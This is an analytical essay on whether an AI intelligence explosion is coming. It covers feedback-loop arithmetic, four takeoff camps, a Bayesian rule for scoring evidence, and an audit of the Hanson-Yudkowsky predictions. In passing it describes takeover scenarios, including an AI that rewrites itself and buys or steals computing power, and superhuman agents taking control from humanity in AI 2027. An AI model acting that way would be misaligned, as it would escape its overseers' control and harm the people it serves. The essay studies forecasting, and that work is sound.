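# Who has been proved right about an AI intelligence explosion, and how could anyone tell?

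## What is an intelligence explosion, and what is in dispute?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems improve it further and faster, and capability rises far beyond the human level. The British statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. People who study AI disagree about whether such a process is possible, how quickly it would run and how much warning would come first. Since about 2020, when AI began to advance very quickly, several of them have said that events have proved them right. Judging those claims requires a clear account of what each side expected and a rule for deciding when an event supports one side over another.

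### Good's argument

The idea is slightly older than Good's name for it. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces it to 1951, when Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines, once started, would probably soon outstrip human powers. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, supplied a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how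 to keep it under control.

The argument establishes less than Good claimed. A machine that beats every human at design can presumably design something better than itself, but the definition doesn't specify how much better, or how long the work would take. Good wrote that a machine of merely ordinary intellect would be uneconomical to build, but guessed that if anyone could build one, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. That guess puts human-level and superhuman machines very close together, and people have argued about the distance ever since.

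Good also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) notes that many people have since questioned this, and he quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the premise that Good left out. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" is that, among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The process keeps going if that holds, but it may not if each increase leads to a smaller one.

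### How the loop grows or fades

In the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, an AI system does AI research that yields a better system, which does more or better research and so yields the next one. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, which works against the loop. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the problem by supposing that Elon Musk swaps his brain for a computer of exactly equal ability whose workings he can edit, and that after a year of tinkering he raises his IQ by one point. The second point might take him longer, because he has used up the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer.

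Suppose the first round of research raises capability by 10 points on some scale, and each gain makes possible a further gain *r* times as large. The total is then 10 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + …). If *r* is 0.5, the gains run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. If *r* is exactly 1, every round adds another 10. If *r* is 1.2, the gains keep growing, and the tenth round alone adds about 52. *r* is how much extra research a gain in capability makes possible, multiplied by how much capability each unit of that research adds. The second factor falls as ideas get harder to find. *r* can also change over time. It could start above 1 and fall as the good ideas run out, or start below 1 and rise as AI takes over tasks for which the research had to wait on people.

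Yudkowsky makes the same point with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction doubled every two minutes when *k*, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron led to, was 1.0006. It would have levelled off if *k* had been below 1. He then describes three possible worlds. In the "fizzle", *k* is below 1, so returns to thinking grow only with the logarithm of the effort, and millions of artificial John von Neumanns achieve little more than one. In the "combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it has been for the world economy over many decades of roughly exponential growth. In the "explosion", *k* is far above 1. To support this last case, he argues that human evolution did not need ever longer stretches of selection to produce each large gain in cognition, and that human inventors could never reinvest their discoveries in faster or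 larger brains, whereas an AI could.

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of a model that Tom Davidson built at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a rough estimate of how strong the two forces might be. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose that by the time human-level AI arrives, ideas have become 100 times harder to find, so the next doubling would take 4 million. But the computers that trained such a system could then run perhaps 100 million copies of it as researchers, 5,000 times the original staff. Dividing 4 million researcher-years by 100 million researchers gives a doubling in about two weeks, and the estimate allows a month.

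Every figure in that estimate is a guess, and the calculation assumes that all the copies can do useful work at once, which may not be possible. If progress has to wait for months-long training runs and new chip factories, as the sceptics in the review suppose, the first few thousand copies will do all the work that doesn't require waiting and the rest will sit idle. Davidson's model has a parameter for this kind of bottleneck, and if its value is low enough, the model no longer produces an explosion.

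### Four questions inside one word

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the period between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it. People use it when answering at least four different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

*How fast?* This question is about how long the period lasts. The research group AI Impacts records that the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted minutes to days as fast and decades or centuries as slow. The slides for *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish the speed at which AI improves from the speed at which its impact on the world grows. The two speeds can differ, for instance if regulators keep capable systems out of use.

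One dispute is about how local the gains would be. They might stay inside one project, which then outpaces everyone else, or spread through an economy in which many firms trade improvements. Either kind of takeoff could be fast or slow.

One dispute is about how smooth progress would be. Capability may stay on its earlier trend, even a steeply rising one, or jump well above it. Such a jump is called a discontinuity.

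*How soon* an intelligence explosion might happen is a separate question from the rest. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but that doesn't weaken his argument about the loop.

People confuse speed and smoothness more often than any other pair. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about progress on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it passes from well below the average person to beyond nearly everyone, and all of society changes. The AI improves by about 0.3% a day in both years, without any sudden jump. Its progress would be a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but people would still have only the year between 66 and 200 to react.

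Davidson expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and then between one and twelve months to become vastly better than people at nearly every cognitive task. Astral Codex Ten had earlier called this sort of view "slow takeoff", but withdrew the label in its review of Davidson.

### Four camps

**Fast and local.** Yudkowsky expects one AI project to become far more capable than the rest of the world. In his scenario, the first system whose self-improvements keep enabling further ones rewrites its own software, buys or steals more computing power, and makes most of this leap before it needs anyone to build a new chip factory. He called this "foom" in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as a book. His favourite precedent is the step from chimpanzees to humans,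 where a modest change in the brain had enormous consequences. A newer defence of the view, *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a simple core of intelligence remains to be discovered, and that whoever finds it will set off a sharp, localized takeoff in an unprepared world.

**Spread across an economy.** Hanson, the other party to that debate, thought the change would resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many people inventing and improving many technologies and no single moment of arrival. He expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, which are scanned human brains running on computers. Yudkowsky understands Hanson's reasoning to be that any one AI is tiny beside an economy of billions of people, so the whole economy will contribute more to AI research than a single system does for itself. He warns that Hanson has not confirmed this account. Hanson still expected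 rapid growth, with the world economy eventually doubling in somewhere between a month and a year.

**Continuous but eventually very fast.** In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) argues that somebody will work out how to make a slightly worse version of very powerful AI before anyone makes the real thing, and that this version will already transform the world. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he grants that powerful AI will improve itself, but adds that cruder AI will already have been doing so more slowly. He therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He is a gradualist in that he expects no large jump on the way, though he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. Yudkowsky answers that small changes in a feedback loop can produce large changes in its output. For example, a nuclear chain reaction with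 a neutron multiplication factor of 1.001 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 0.999. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky also concedes that one can always find some step of the process that was continuous, but denies that this will make the consequences gradual.

**Some doubt that an explosion is coming.** In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects that it will one day do so without people. He doubts that this will lead to an explosion, because he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If his measure of strength corresponds to the *r* of the earlier arithmetic, *r* is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop would add between 11% and 25% to any improvement before dying out. He says that he could be wrong and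 that the data are poor. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running huge numbers of AI agents would not cause an explosion either. A crowd of agents solves many problems sooner, but its advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly as the crowd grows. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion. According to the blog Noahpinion, they find that AI progress has sped up while each unit of it has cost more than the last, and they conclude from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

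The four camps differ on more than one question. Naam and Yudkowsky disagree about the value of *r*. Yudkowsky and Christiano both think the loop will run away, but they disagree about what the world will look like in the years before it does.

Short timelines aren't specific to any camp either. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* combines early arrival with gradual takeoff in its title, and Yudkowsky listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things we probably cannot know. So the arrival of powerful AI sooner than most people expected is, by itself, weak evidence about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano has the better theory. But a gradualist who expects human-level AI very soon should also expect economic growth to be picking up already, since gradualists think the upheaval starts some years before human-level AI.

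### When does an event favour one view?

Good was among the first advocates of Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as evidence comes in. Its basic rule is what a dispute like this one needs. Take two views, A and B, and an event that may or may not happen. The likelihood ratio is the probability that A gave the event in advance, divided by the probability that B gave it. When the event happens, multiply the odds on A against B by that ratio:

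odds afterwards = odds before × (probability under A ÷ probability under B)

Suppose view A implied a 60% chance of the event and view B implied 30%. The ratio is 2, so the event doubles the odds on A. A reader who started with even odds should now hold odds of 2 to 1 on A, and a reader who started at 1 to 4 should now hold 1 to 2. They still disagree about which view is likelier, but the event gave them the same amount of evidence. Doubling the odds takes one bit of evidence, and in general the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. If both views had implied a 60% chance, the ratio would be 1 and the event would provide zero bits, or no evidence for either view over the other, however impressive it was and however loudly one side had predicted it.

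If the event doesn't happen, that must count too. In the first example, A would have given that outcome 40% and B 70%, so the odds on A would have fallen to four sevenths of their previous value, a loss of about 0.8 bits. Small differences in probability add up slowly. If the probabilities are 60% under A and 55% under B, eight independent events of this kind would all have to happen to favor A by one bit.

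By this standard, much of what has happened in AI is weak evidence for choosing between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano expects steady trends that steepen. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected the economy to grow at around 5% a year until a superhuman AI abruptly ends the world. Another year in which the usual measures stay on trend is likely on both views, so the ratio is close to 1. A year in which world output grew by 30% while people were still in charge would favor Christiano, because only his account leads one to expect it.

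## Who says events since 2020 have proved them right?

Members of every camp have nevertheless said that events since 2020 support them. In that year OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that was trained to predict text but turned out to also translate, answer questions and write simple programs. A fifth group, forecasters who expected powerful AI to arrive soon, has made the same claim, though its members don't all agree about takeoff.

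### Yudkowsky and GPT-3

Yudkowsky made his clearest claim to have been proved right on 5 September 2021, when he told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that reality was "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis". They were talking in the same series of online conversations as Yudkowsky and Christiano, and he was referring to his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. As he remembered it, Hanson had expected AI to need training in many specific domains, with little carrying over between them, and so had not thought that something like GPT-3 should exist. Yudkowsky had replied that humans have a visual cortex but can design cars without a "Car Design Cortex". He brought up the debate because Ngo had suggested that people might build AIs that understand the world better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky offered it as a practical hint that abilities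 come bundled together more than Ngo supposed.

This means that Yudkowsky was wrong too, because his position was still too close to Hanson's. He had argued that complex designs would generalize across domains, and GPT-3 generalized more than he predicted, with a simpler design. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a scale runs from 0, where engineers must build every skill separately, to 20, where one simple design learns everything. If Hanson stood at 3, Yudkowsky at 10 and GPT-3 at 15, then Hanson missed by 12 and Yudkowsky by 5. Yudkowsky could claim to have won the argument even though his prediction failed, because Hanson's was further off.

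The point matters for foom because it affects whether one project could get far ahead of its rivals. If broad competence takes thousands of separate skills, no single project is likely to collect them all first. If one simple design is enough, the first project to find it might take a large lead, although a simple design is also easier to copy.

Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky over Hanson, but thought it was also some evidence against Yudkowsky's own view that skilled reasoning and the pursuit of real-world goals go together, since GPT-3 could do a fair amount of reasoning without being much of an agent. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 was a complicated case. He saw it as a huge number of memorized shallow patterns, and suspected that enlarging such models would not by itself produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad competence of a human mind.

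An obvious difficulty is that GPT-3 got better because people gave it more data and computing power, not because it improved itself. In the next conversation in the series, Ngo and Yudkowsky discuss what this means for the 2008 argument. Yudkowsky says he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his most powerful answer to Hanson's objections. He had missed a more boring way for those objections to fail, which was that somebody could use 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem and make progress. He compares himself to a company founder who worries about serving a million users and then fails because he can't hire enough programmers to build the app.

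Yudkowsky still calls his original argument "unfalsified". He says he had always presented self-improvement as the way an AI would get far beyond a certain level, not as the way AI would reach human-level generality. If so, nothing has tested the argument yet. Ngo replied that it depended on an unstated premise, that nothing else would come first and make self-improvement less relevant. He said this premise turns a correct argument about the wrong subject into an incorrect argument. He also said that anyone who had known in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming should have been less confident that self-improvement was the thing to think about. Yudkowsky agreed that people should state such premises openly, but he did not see why the surprise should make anyone suspect this part of his theory.

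In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3 also supported Christiano's view. Yudkowsky allowed that it was some evidence for "the Dario viewpoint", which he considered close to Christiano's. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, had expected language models to keep getting better as they were made bigger, and Yudkowsky credited him with something like an advance prediction. Ngo then asked Yudkowsky what he had predicted between about 2008 and 2015 about the abilities AI would have before AGI. Yudkowsky couldn't recall anything in particular, and said he couldn't normally get such predictions from his model of the future.

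Yudkowsky also conceded somewhat on speed. He had long thought that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein was tiny compared with the whole range of possible minds, so an AI would cross it almost at once. But DeepMind's Go programs took a couple of years to go from professional strength to beating the world's best players, and he now thought the interval a little wider. Elsewhere he said that growth through sheer computing power made it more plausible that AI would spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence before any foom began. So in 2021 he claimed victory over Hanson but did not claim that GPT-3 had refuted Christiano.

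### The case for Hanson

Hanson's defenders point to how modern AI is made. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power and a large share of the text people have ever put online, and several companies sell the results to customers around the world. That doesn't look much like one project making a breakthrough in private. In a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's record, one critic argued that Hanson's emphasis on computing power and "content" had been more accurate. The critic found it hard to defend the idea that a team of programmers in a basement, with some deep new insights and the computers of the mid-2000s, could have built an AI that took over the world.

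The same critic would not say that Hanson had done well overall. Hanson had spoken favourably of Cyc, a long-running attempt to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which now looks like a dead end. He had also put too much weight on AI needing many different modules. Another participant was amazed that anyone could think a decade of deep learning had vindicated Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an audit of the predictions in the 2008 debate, concludes that Hanson "probably does a little better".

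The market is the easiest part of this case for outsiders to observe. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) describes ChatGPT as dominant among ordinary users, while Anthropic competes mainly for businesses and programmers. xAI and Google also have their own products. This specialization and competition is what we would expect from Hanson's picture of a broad economy, at least until one firm pulls ahead of the others.

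Hanson has mostly restated his view. He wrote *AI risk, again* (2023) in response to people who were alarmed by ChatGPT and said its makers had been irresponsible because such a system might have killed everyone. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from someone in Yudkowsky's camp, quotes his main claim that, if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which the economy may double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. Hanson says growth is steady within each era because any one innovation is usually tiny compared with the whole economy.

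In a later podcast debate he said that he watches the share of jobs that machines can do more cheaply than people, and that it was "not at all crazy" to think people would still be better at some jobs in 2100. He also argued that earlier accelerations of growth were visible as they began, so anyone tracking the right statistics should see the next one coming. His opponent wasn't reassured, arguing that a species of tiger that noticed human industry speeding up in the late 1700s would have had a few decades' warning but would have needed hundreds of thousands of years to evolve a response.

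One of these positions could be right and another wrong. The large number of AI companies is evidence about whether gains stay within one project, but it doesn't support Hanson's dates, which are far later than those of almost everyone else in the dispute. If AI from a hundred competing firms took over most jobs in the 2030s, Hanson would have been right that gains would spread across many projects but badly wrong about the timing.

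### Steady progress and a great deal of money

The gradualists point out that AI has improved along fairly smooth curves, and that it has attracted huge investment and earned large revenues before any takeoff. Christiano's theory leads one to expect both, since weaker versions of powerful AI should already be on sale by then. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky that he thought Yudkowsky was too unsure that AI spending would keep growing and too ready to expect measurable trends to break.

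In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman sided with Christiano on this point. AI Impacts had worked hard to collect data on past technologies and look for big jumps. Shulman said that even for nuclear weapons, an extreme case, the large gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. He also said AI progress looked quite continuous on the available measures, such as ratings in games and error on fixed benchmarks.

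Collier puts OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at more than $2 billion by the end of 2023, about a year after it launched ChatGPT. Matthews (2026) reports in *The AI people have been right a lot* that investment in AI infrastructure was on track to reach between $650 billion and $700 billion in 2026. Yudkowsky had earlier told Ngo that he expected AI to have little effect on GDP before AGI. He thought early AI would do one new thing at a time, businesses would take the profit from adding it to human work, and few would attempt anything more ambitious.

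Large AI revenues are compatible with that account, though. A company can earn billions while world output grows at its usual rate. Christiano predicted that world output would double in four years, so AI revenue and investment are at most the beginning of what he described.

One forum commenter, partway through rereading the 2021 exchange, thought that Christiano "looks mildly better" than Yudkowsky because Christiano had predicted more revenue, investment and general impact before AGI, and a smoother rise in coding ability. The commenter found it hard to be sure, partly because Yudkowsky had mostly not wanted to make confident predictions. Christiano had also been wrong in an aside about the chipmaker Nvidia, and had lost a bet with Yudkowsky about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

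Another forum participant, who leans towards a fast takeoff, admitted they were mildly surprised by how smooth progress had been. But they didn't think this settled much, because people who favored the fast-takeoff view had expected sudden change to begin only once AI was good enough to do AI research and improve itself.

### No runaway so far

Sceptics can accept nearly everything in the previous paragraphs and still argue that no explosion has happened. AI has helped people build better AI for years, but people are still involved in the work. Naam thinks the feedback loop exists but is several times too weak to sustain itself.

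In November 2026, Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy and works at OpenAI, distinguished two kinds of recursion in a post that he said reflected only his own views. In "weak recursion", a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, as when smiths used iron to make more iron, or railways carried the materials for laying more track. In "strong recursion", a technology plans and builds its own successor without people. Ball saw plenty of evidence that weak recursion was happening at AI companies on a large and growing scale, but almost no evidence of strong recursion. He still thought that weak recursion alone could make AI improve faster over the following year than it ever had.

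*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) is more useful than most sceptical writing because it commits its author to a date. The author had imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 about having been right, then realized that this wouldn't count without a public prediction. The paper predicts that at the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". The deadline is clear, but people could disagree about what "meaningfully" requires. A company whose AI writes most of its code may think the prediction failed, while a sceptic who sees humans choosing every project may think it came true.

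The absence of a runaway is evidence about whether AI self-improvement has become strong enough to sustain itself. How much it counts against Yudkowsky depends on when he thought that process would start. If self-improvement takes off only after AI can do nearly all of the research alone, then he too should have expected years in which AI did part of the research and no explosion followed.

### The people who said it would be soon

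Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of the future, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He later became the lead author of AI 2027, a scenario that ends with superhuman AI agents able to take control from humanity. When 2026 arrived, Clara Collier of the magazine Asterisk went through the older story with him and described its predictions as "frighteningly accurate".

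One success was Kokotajlo's prediction that in 2025 making models bigger would no longer be the exciting part. Developers would instead run them for longer in what he called bureaucracies, where one copy of a model calls on another and a third reviews the work before anyone sees an answer. He and Collier consider these much the same as today's agent frameworks. Kokotajlo also forecast that AI companies would earn enough in 2023 to recoup training costs of more than $100 million, which few people were predicting in 2021. Collier says that this happened.

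Kokotajlo did worse on politics and chip factories. In his story, AI propaganda becomes so pervasive that by 2026 Western liberals and conservatives use separate sets of technology. He says he basically got this wrong, although he thinks hidden propaganda might be as common as he feared without anyone having measured it. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but nearly all the new chip factories ran late and the shortage got worse.

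Collier asked Kokotajlo how much this record should raise her confidence in AI 2027. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. The first story covers the steps from models that predict text to models that write it, then to models that reason in writing, and then to agents. AI 2027 requires several more transitions, including very large teams of agents, new kinds of architecture and the intelligence explosion itself. Kokotajlo thinks these transitions should make AI 2027 harder to get right, even though it forecasts fewer years ahead.

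The older story ends before any takeoff begins. In it, AI is not yet adding to economic growth in 2026. Someone who believes in foom could have written most of it, and so could someone who thinks AI will slowly transform the economy over thirty years.

Collier and Kokotajlo did disagree about what comes afterwards. Kokotajlo thinks economists who rule out growth above 10% a year are mistaking an unfamiliar claim for an absurd one, since growth was once far slower than it is now and some living things, such as rabbits and grass, reproduce within weeks. Collier answered that at almost any moment in history it would have been correct to predict that you were not about to live through an industrial revolution. They disagree about the odds before the evidence comes in, and a good record of predictions about chatbots and agents does little to settle that.

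Other people have made the wider claim that those who trust the trend keep predicting better than those who doubt it. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the doubters' habit "exponential blindness". Its example involves METR, an organization that rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. On a simple extrapolation, that length doubles every five to seven months. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania released a paper arguing that the curve was about to flatten, and on the same day OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the trend. The essay says that this effectively debunked the paper, but two more points on a curve can't show that it will never flatten. They also don't help decide between Yudkowsky's theory and Christiano's, since another year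 on trend fits both.

### Two concessions

Some of the people who give the worriers the most credit once dismissed them, or still oppose much of what they want. Dylan Matthews, then a journalist, went to a conference of effective altruists in 2015 and was dismayed to find so many of them talking about AI risk. He wrote in Vox that a technology that didn't exist was distracting a movement that could do great good for poor people and animals. Eleven years later, Matthews says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would have been preparing for it. He now thinks those institutions are worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it.

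Matthews also cites specific forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two analysts from the same community, made predictions about AI in 2025 that he calls very accurate. Their main error was to expect AI companies to earn much less than they did. In his 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, which struck many people as wild. The actual amount now looks likely to be 25% to 35% higher.

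Matthews says his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not failing to adopt a particular theory of its dangers, since the people he met in 2015 disagreed about the dangers then and still do. He still doubts that the world economy will grow by 30% a year, and does not expect robot factories in the desert any time soon. He is not a detached observer, because he works for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long supported work on AI risk, but publicly calling his best-known article on the subject a blunder could also hurt his reputation.

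Ball also makes a concession. He was arguing against people who said they felt physically ill after new evidence of faster AI research at Anthropic. He thinks that many of them treat any use of AI to improve AI as the first step towards human disempowerment, and that this could lead to bad laws. Yet he told his readers not to dismiss them, because in broad strokes they "have gotten an awful lot about AI right so far". This praise is more convincing because it comes from an opponent, but it is for their general record, and Ball goes on to disagree with them about recursive self-improvement.

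Matthews and Ball mainly praise a record of taking AI seriously early and expecting it soon. Someone can have that record and be wrong about takeoff, or the reverse. Christiano told Yudkowsky in 2021 that he thought Yudkowsky's timelines were generally too short. If very powerful AI arrives sooner than Christiano expected, but after several years of accelerating growth in the world economy, Yudkowsky will have predicted the timing better and Christiano the takeoff. The underestimates of revenue don't divide neatly by camp either. Cotra and Wildeford came from the community that expected AI to matter soon, yet they underestimated the revenue that gradualists now cite as evidence.

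The claims line up with the questions about takeoff like this:

| Camp | Claimed evidence | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and local: Yudkowsky | GPT-3 had a simple design and could do many kinds of task | Locality, and only indirectly |
| Spread across an economy: Hanson's defenders | AI needs vast computing power and human-written text, and many firms sell it | Locality |
| Continuous: Christiano and Shulman | Measured progress has been steady, and revenue and investment came before any takeoff | Smoothness |
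| Sceptics: Naam and others | AI has helped with AI research for years without a runaway | Speed |
| Forecasters of early arrival: Kokotajlo, Cotra, Wildeford, Aschenbrenner | Agents, revenue and spending arrived roughly when they said, or came in higher | Date |
| Former or present critics: Matthews and Ball | The people who took AI seriously early have been right about a lot | Mostly date, and how much AI would matter |

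## What did the 2008 debaters predict, and who did better?

Both Yudkowsky's claim to have beaten Hanson and the reply from Hanson's defenders depend on what the two men wrote between 2008 and 2013. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects most of it: the blog posts they exchanged in late 2008, a transcript of a live debate at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and several later pieces, including Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

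At Jane Street, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson counted this as a win, but thought people could probably learn little about him from it, since contrarians usually win such votes.

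Events since then are a better test of who was right, but neither man made his predictions easy to score. Commenting on the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, Hanson said that before scoring anyone's forecasts he would want a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items. His debate with Yudkowsky has many rival forecasts but very few probabilities, so anyone scoring it has to guess how confident each man was.

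In 2023 a LessWrong writer who goes by 1a3orn audited the predictions anyway, in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. The audit covers only this book, which makes it harder to cherry-pick remarks from the debaters' decades of writing. 1a3orn looked for predictions that could now be checked against strong evidence, and preferred those the debaters had repeated. For each one, 1a3orn asked whether a reader who believed Hanson or one who believed Yudkowsky would have been more surprised by the next fifteen years, which is an informal way of estimating a likelihood ratio. 1a3orn admits skimming the parts that seemed irrelevant, and thinks any major mistake is probably a statement the audit missed. The audit has five items that 1a3orn found fairly easy to judge and two that were harder.

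### Cyc and brain emulations

Yudkowsky's clearest win is over Cyc. Hanson argued that AI programs learn slowly because they know so little, and that Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, was right to have people enter facts by hand until a program knew enough to read and learn for itself. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge in some form. Yudkowsky replied that almost everything in Cyc was fake knowledge, and that he wouldn't fear Cyc even if it had a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon. Today's leading AI systems work without Cyc's database. Hanson had hedged a little by saying that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best ability to start with, and by 2011 he acknowledged that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or put it in the wrong format.

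Yudkowsky also did better on emulations. Hanson thought it slightly more likely that a scanned human brain would run on a computer before anyone programmed a human-level AI, while Yudkowsky expected AI to come first. AI has advanced enormously since 2008, and emulations look about as distant as they did then. But both men gave very wide ranges of dates, and Hanson only slightly favoured the wrong order, so 1a3orn treats this as a small point in Yudkowsky's favour.

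### Can AI projects share what they learn?

Two of the easy items concern sharing, and Hanson did better on both. Yudkowsky argued that AIs would struggle to share what they had learned. If two of them saw an apple for the first time and each formed its own concepts, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language", even if both ran the same program. AIs with different designs would find it harder still, and every project he had seen at conferences had its own design. Hanson answered that a new technology usually starts out in a wide variety of styles and then settles on one, after which people compete over small variations and can share parts.

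The field did settle on neural networks, and largely on one kind, the transformer. Engineers now routinely take the internal representations that one network has learned and use them for other tasks. They can also merge two image generators that share a design and training data by averaging the numbers inside them. 1a3orn calls Hanson the clear winner.

Commenters objected to this call more than to any other. One wrote that two language models can't directly exchange what they have learned, and that developers almost always train new models from scratch. Another would have given Yudkowsky the item for that reason, and was surprised by how much AI companies throw away. Others replied that averaging also works for some language models if they began as copies of the same partly trained network. They also said that hobbyists were improving small models by training them on text written by GPT-4.

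Hanson was plainly right that designs would converge. His win on how easy it is to trade content looks narrower than 1a3orn suggests, because it depends heavily on what counts as trading. Yudkowsky was writing about learned content that passes directly from one mind to another, whereas the best examples on Hanson's side involve engineers who reuse a network or train one on another's output.

The other question about sharing was whether improvements to the programs themselves would spread. Yudkowsky thought an AI would find it much easier to modify its own code than to sell the modification to an AI running different code, so the gains would probably stay with the AI that made them. He later acknowledged that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques, but kept his overall position. Hanson expected improvements to spread, and 1a3orn considers him entirely correct, because a better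 transformer would help anyone working on speech, text or images.

A company can still keep such an improvement secret. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky raised the possibility that AI projects would behave like financial firms, which don't show competitors their key insights. But secrecy is a choice, and in 2008 he argued that incompatible software would keep improvements from spreading even if nobody kept them secret.

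### Algorithms against computing power

In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that one could build a mind about as formidable as a human's on an ordinary desktop computer, "or maybe even a desktop computer from 1996". He called this a very rough eyeball estimate with no real numbers behind it. But he consistently expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, though he couldn't rule out that some large agency would use huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously.

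1a3orn thinks Hanson was right about perhaps the central trend in modern AI, the growth in computing power used for training. People usually date the deep learning revolution to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. 1a3orn thinks the most important thing about AlexNet was that it ran on graphics chips, which let its creators make it far bigger than they otherwise could have. Over the next eight years, the computing power used for training runs doubled about every six months. Anyone who had believed Yudkowsky would have found this extremely surprising.

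Yudkowsky can defend his estimate because it was about what somebody could build if they understood intelligence well enough, and nobody has shown that such a program is impossible. He later told Ngo that recent results had needed huge computing power because of the researchers' cognitive limitations, not because of a basic fact about computer science. That may be true, but it defends only his claim about what is possible. He had also predicted that people would find the right algorithms without needing vast amounts of hardware first.

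Some commenters defended Yudkowsky on different grounds, noting that newer models often match older ones several times their size. He had expected computing power to play a minor role, but one commenter replied that even in the analyses most favourable to him, it usually accounts for about half of the progress.

### Human knowledge and deep insights

The two harder items are more central to the debate. One is how much an AI would need the knowledge people have already built up. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is great because of thousands of little things rather than any one feature. He thought machines would stay far behind people unless they could somehow inherit what people know. Yudkowsky answered with his usual example of chimpanzees, which have skills we lack, such as drawing ants out of a nest with a branch, but don't outperform us in any science.

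Language models are evidence for Hanson, since they learn from so much human writing. 1a3orn notes that Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 authors for the data, more than for the architecture. AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without studying human games, is evidence for Yudkowsky. 1a3orn thinks who did better depends on which kind of system matters more for general intelligence, and that neither man's prediction was clear enough to count as correct. One commenter would have judged Hanson the winner, because the systems that caused the excitement in 2023 relied so heavily on imitating people.

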